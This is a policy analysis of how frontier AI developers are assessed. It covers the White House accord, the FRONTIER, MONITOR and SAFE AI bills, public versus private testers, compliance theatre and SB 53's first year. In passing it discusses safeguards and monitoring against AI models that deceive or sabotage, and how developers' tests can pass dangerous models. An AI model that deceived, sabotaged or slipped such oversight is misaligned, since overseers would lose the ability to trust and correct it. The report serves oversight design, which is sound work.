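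### What the White House accord commits companies to

The accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026 concerns outside assessment by private bodies, and none of its four steps involves testing by the government. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the steps:

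1. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

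The third step goes further than the Illinois compliance audit because it includes checking whether the controls work. But the accord's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, while an Illinois developer must publish its audit report. The term "evaluator" is also loose enough for companies to count work they have already commissioned, as OpenAI has done with its embedded assessments.

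The accord is not legally binding and creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's only reference to law, which is that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

A company could make the promises binding by copying them into its California framework, since the state can seek a fine if the company breaks that framework. A company that advertised an audit it never had might also face a claim for deceiving customers, although that would be a new use of consumer protection law.

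The accord at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

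### Four proposals in Congress

The federal proposals began with audits and moved toward government control over releases. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would have required independent audits and given CAISI a statutory basis. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, much as in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft defined a safety incident more broadly than the states did, because the incident would not have needed to cause actual harm. The draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

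The draft's effect on state law attracted the most criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state rules for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said these could have included all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but still harmful overall because of the preemption clause. That judgment seems fair for audits in particular, because Illinois would have risked losing an audit requirement it had already enacted in exchange for a federal one that Congress might later weaken.

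Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act. It would have required large developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It also would have let the government suspend a model's development or use. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement 17 days before the bill appeared, so whether the bill overrode it would have depended largely on the meaning of "new".

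Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

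| Proposal | Who would assess models | Main government power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Independent auditors | Oversight of frameworks and audits | Overrides many state rules for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Independent auditors | Suspend a model | Overrides new state laws on audits and disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
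| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approve each advanced model before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block releases | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, so they could have examined models like those in the Hugging Face incident. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

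Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in July 2027, government testing would begin in January 2029, a year after the first Illinois audit duties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but would have few government test results to base them on.

None of these proposals is law. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

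Even if a federal testing law passed, a developer tested by federal evaluators might still have to hire an auditor for Illinois. The state accepts a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard includes independent audits, and testing by government employees might not count.

### Public testers and private assessors compared

The SAFE AI Act would use public testers, while Illinois relies on private auditors. The MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts mix the two approaches, with private bodies assessing and officials deciding.

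| | Public testers | Private assessors | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on weapons and cyberattack | Strong on agents, deception and company procedures | Can combine both |
| Pay | Civil service salaries | Market rates, often paid by the developer | Market rates for assessors; the state could collect the fees |
| Speed | Depends on staff numbers | Depends on finding a qualified assessor | Adds a government review |
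| Classified knowledge | Available | Only with clearance | The state can run the secret tests |
| Political pressure | Direct | Mostly indirect | Direct where officials can block a release |
| Capture by developers | Through future jobs and voluntary access | Through fees, future jobs and access | Possible on both sides |

#### Secrets and salaries

Governments' clearest advantage in testing is their access to classified knowledge. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires knowing which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. A private assessor without clearance can count how often the model refuses, but it can't reliably tell a useful answer from a plausible but wrong one. The advantage is much smaller in tests for deception or loss of control, where most of the expertise is outside government.

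Governments find it harder to pay for that expertise. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year, and UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers several times as much. A tester who hopes to join a developer later has a reason not to offend it, even though the state pays the tester's salary.

#### Queues

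The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make models pass an assessment before release. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers, but warns that such a requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

If testing one model takes 12 people 20 working days, as estimated for the EU's Code, an office with 12 testers can handle one model at a time. If four developers submit models in the same month, the last will wait 12 weeks for testing to begin and 16 weeks for the results. That developer would complain to ministers, and the office would probably cut each test to a week. An office with 48 testers could test all four models at once, but many of its testers would have little to do in a quiet month.

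Supporters of private assessment expect a market to solve this problem. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Competition could bring more people into the field over time, but it could also let developers shop for a lenient verifier.

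#### Fees for drug approval

American drug regulation shows that industry can largely fund a government examiner. In the late 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took more than two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application in return for meeting review targets. Those targets are now ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and industry fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

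FDA drug reviews became much faster, but safety may have suffered. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI office with 30 days to test each model would face the same pressure, with far less experience of which warning signs matter.

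The cost itself would be manageable. A team of 48 testers would cost about $22 million a year at the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgeted. If developers released 24 models a year, a fee of about $930,000 per model would cover it. That is roughly a fifth of the fee a drug company pays.

Companies pay the FDA but cannot take an application to a more lenient agency, an important difference from private auditing. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose them. CAISI falls between the FDA and private auditors, because developers can't choose a rival agency but can decline to take part.

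The FDA also leaves the main trials to companies, and its staff reanalyze the data and inspect the sites. This has worked because the law specifies what kind of evidence a company must submit and FDA reviewers can reject it. The United States does not yet have such a law for frontier AI, or reviewers with that power.

#### Political pressure

A government testing body answers to politicians, who can change its purpose. In 2025 the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the American government replaced it with "standards". British ministers also took bias and free speech out of UK AISI's remit.

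A government that could block releases might use that power against a developer for reasons other than safety. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on some military uses of its models. If the administration had also had to approve Anthropic's next model, it could have delayed the model during the dispute and cited safety as the reason. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it might have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks. A law could reduce these risks by requiring the government to explain each refusal in writing and letting developers appeal to a court.

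#### Dividing the work

Under a mixed scheme, officials could run the tests that require secret information while private assessors did the rest. Article 92 would also allow a partly mixed approach, because it lets the European Commission appoint experts for its own evaluations. But officials who rely on a private body's report must be able to recognize a poor test, so the regulator needs some testers of its own.

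A regulator that repeated the private tests on five of 24 models a year would need only five to six full-time staff, because the work would take 5 × 12 × 20 = 1,200 working days. The private assessors would not know in advance which models the regulator had picked.

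## Judging whether a mandated assessment was more than paperwork

When a law requires an assessment but doesn't specify how to do it, a developer can choose tests its model will pass, set its own pass mark, and hire an auditor who hopes to win next year's contract. Critics call the result compliance theatre because the paperwork is complete but nobody has learned whether the model is dangerous.

A clean report is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to get one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. One developer uses an easy test that 90% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones would pass. After a clean result, the chance that its model is dangerous is

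(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.3%

Another developer uses a hard test that only 20% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones would pass. A clean result then leaves

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Both developers can truthfully publish "We tested the model and found no dangerous capability", but readers learn almost nothing from the first developer's report. The same applies to an auditor's opinion, which is why the favorable readings that Gujarat's polluting plants paid for were so uninformative.

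*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that vague promises, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", leave an auditor even less to test.

### The case for leaving the content open

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. An early 2024 statute delaying any model that scored above 25% on the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks would have delayed almost nothing at first and much of the industry by late 2025.

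A fixed test also encourages developers to train for it. If the law listed 200 virology questions, a developer could teach its model to fail those questions without removing its knowledge of neighboring subjects.

Legislators may also guess wrong about the risk. California's legislators wrote one part of SB 53 in detail, the definition of a critical safety incident. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether any of the three state laws required a report.

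Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Critics reply that that evidence is thin. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risk calls for proven capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also calls mere transparency insufficient.

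The arguments for flexibility in the tests themselves are strong, because test questions go out of date within months. They don't justify letting the developer also set the pass mark or choose the auditor, since a rule about who hires the auditor doesn't go out of date that quickly.

Between a fixed list of tests and complete freedom, a law can fix part of the content.

| What the law fixes | Example | What a developer could still do |
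|---|---|---|
| An outcome | SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Rely on weak tests until a court disagrees |
| Minimum methods | The EU Code's rules on elicitation, testing time and random samples | Use sound methods and set a lenient risk tier |
| Standards that an agency updates | Rules that New York's new office could write | Lobby the agency, or exploit the delay before it acts |

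Minimum standards for testing methods are probably the best place to start. A rule that testers must have at least as much computing power as a likely attacker will still make sense after today's hacking tests are obsolete, and an auditor can check it without being an expert hacker. An agency could also score safety frameworks against common criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers 65, drawing on industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For Illinois, NYU's center suggests a cheaper step, having the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

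### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of commercial algorithms since July 2023, longer than any other law. Employers in the city that use software to score or rank job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for race and gender bias. They must post the results and tell applicants about the software.

The city requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 has complied.

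The city left most other choices open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer decides whether its software "substantially" assists its decisions, and so whether the law applies.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 95% of employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use the software it covers. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is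 a violation. Most of the employers studied hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so rates across the city may differ.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told another group of researchers that many tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a posted ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. The maximum fine for not posting is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year.

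DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

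According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations beyond the complaints it receives. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

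The law may still have done some good. One employer said it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city, and *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's most likely benefit is to make employers measure their tools and discuss them. Too few results are public to tell whether discrimination fell.

The frontier AI laws avoid the city's worst mistake, since compute and revenue determine which companies they cover. But null compliance could reappear for individual models. If a developer updates its model and publishes no transparency report, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or decided the update was not a substantial modification. Illinois does better on publication because developers must post the audit report whatever the result.

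### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is closer to the frontier AI laws, because it requires companies to assess broad "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, and prescribes no test for them. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have sold the company related consulting services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. These rules are tighter than those for the Illinois audit.

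The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the company has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The company must then publish the audit report and its response.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and X hired FTI Consulting. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, chose Holistic AI, a specialist in algorithm audits. Auditors criticized companies on some duties and passed them on many others, so paying for an audit did not guarantee a favorable opinion. But in some cases auditors declined to judge compliance with duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so the public got no independent assessment of some of the points that worried the regulator most.

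The audits have produced a public list of recommendations and responses, but it is hard to tell which improvements companies would have made anyway. The Commission's first fine under the Act came from a case it opened against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over its verification check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. AI regulators should keep their own investigators, who can start from a suspicion, because an audit covers what the company and its auditor agreed to examine.

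### The breast implant company and its certifier

An assessment can meet its legal requirements and still miss the danger, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. It filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. European law required an outside body to certify the company's quality system, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

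TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. During that time it never examined the business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records would have shown that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

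In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect the product or read business records, unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. That year the EU adopted rules requiring a surprise inspection at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices.

An auditor of an AI developer faces the same choice between examining the procedure and examining the product. A compliance audit under the Illinois law can examine only the procedure. If the auditor also picks a model without notice, has a saved copy and reruns a test the company promised, the company has much less chance to arrange a good result. Computing records can serve the same purpose as the gel purchases, because training a model uses chips whether or not anyone lists the model.

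### The first year of SB 53

ZwillGen notes that California's first official summaries are due from January 2027 and will include the attorney general's anonymized account of employees' reports. Until then, the record consists of what companies have published and outsiders' analysis of it.

Many companies had frameworks before the law took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025.

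For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The index reports that the updated frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute could not identify who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its grades are judgments, but anyone can check these gaps against the companies' documents.

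Developers also revise their frameworks in ways that readers can easily miss. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Companies gave some account of what had changed for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. These accounts clearly identified 140 of the changes, mentioned 134 only in general terms and omitted 118. Across all the revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where companies gave an account, they did not clearly mention 70% of the weakened commitments or 52% of the strengthened ones.

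Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised text refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels. An auditor could have tested a model against the old wording, but people could disagree about whether a model meets the new one.

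SB 53's rule that companies must justify material changes does not seem to have helped. Companies did not clearly mention 60% of changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in those made afterward. Zhu draws no causal conclusion because there were only three revisions before and five after. Zhu used language models for most of the coding, and no other person independently checked it, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

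Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Assessors also need the earlier versions themselves. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and published a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But it removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can no longer check what it had promised in March 2026. The Illinois auditor should ask for every version in force during the audit period.

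*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, but concedes that outsiders without access to internal models may struggle to confirm a report. The larger problem is probably that developers can report honestly on promises that demand little of them.

### A checklist for readers of an assessment

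Five questions help a regulator, journalist or customer judge a published assessment. A test "fails" here if its result counts against the developer.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Could the test have failed? | The same test run on a model known to have the skill; the result that would have delayed release | Every model has passed, and nobody can name a failing result |
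| Who set the threshold, and when? | Dated versions of the framework | The company explains the threshold for the first time alongside the result |
| What access did the developer refuse? | A list of requests and refusals, and the publication terms | The report mentions only "appropriate access" |
| Did any finding change a decision? | A dated record of a delay, a new safeguard or a corrected claim | Every finding leads to a recommendation for next year |
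| What happens after a bad report? | The name of someone who can stop the release; a deadline for the company's response; a regulator able to act | The report goes to the executives who approved the release |

Even a good assessment will leave some questions only partly answered. Four companies let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval, but Charnock and colleagues note that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A list of refusals is therefore best treated as a minimum.

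A company's own record can show whether an assessment affected its decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on it (Fortune, 2026). This is better evidence of an effect than any number of clean results, because the finding delayed the company's work.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

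OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, is mixed evidence on whether the assessment was more than paperwork. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and its framework calls for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models. The report led the Midas Project to complain that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, which was the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53.

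Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's defence that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said this model did not have it.

The cybersecurity assessment counted against the developer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but treated it as High. The autonomy assessment is much weaker. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it used stand-in tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

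OpenAI set both thresholds. It described the framework's wording as ambiguous and explained its reading in the report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. A dated internal document could help settle the disagreement if it showed that OpenAI read the rule the same way before testing the model.

The public dispute doesn't resolve the question about access. The Midas Project had to argue from public documents because SB 53 gave it no right to see the autonomy results or the advice of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. The missing answer doesn't prove a violation, but it is a reason to give the autonomy conclusion less weight.

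The assessment did change a decision, since the High rating led OpenAI to apply its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI did not apply the safeguards against deception and sabotage, and it based that choice on the weaker of the two assessments.

Nobody had to answer the Midas Project's complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the same dispute arose in Illinois after 2028, an auditor with access to the test results would have to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework, and OpenAI would have to publish the auditor's conclusion.
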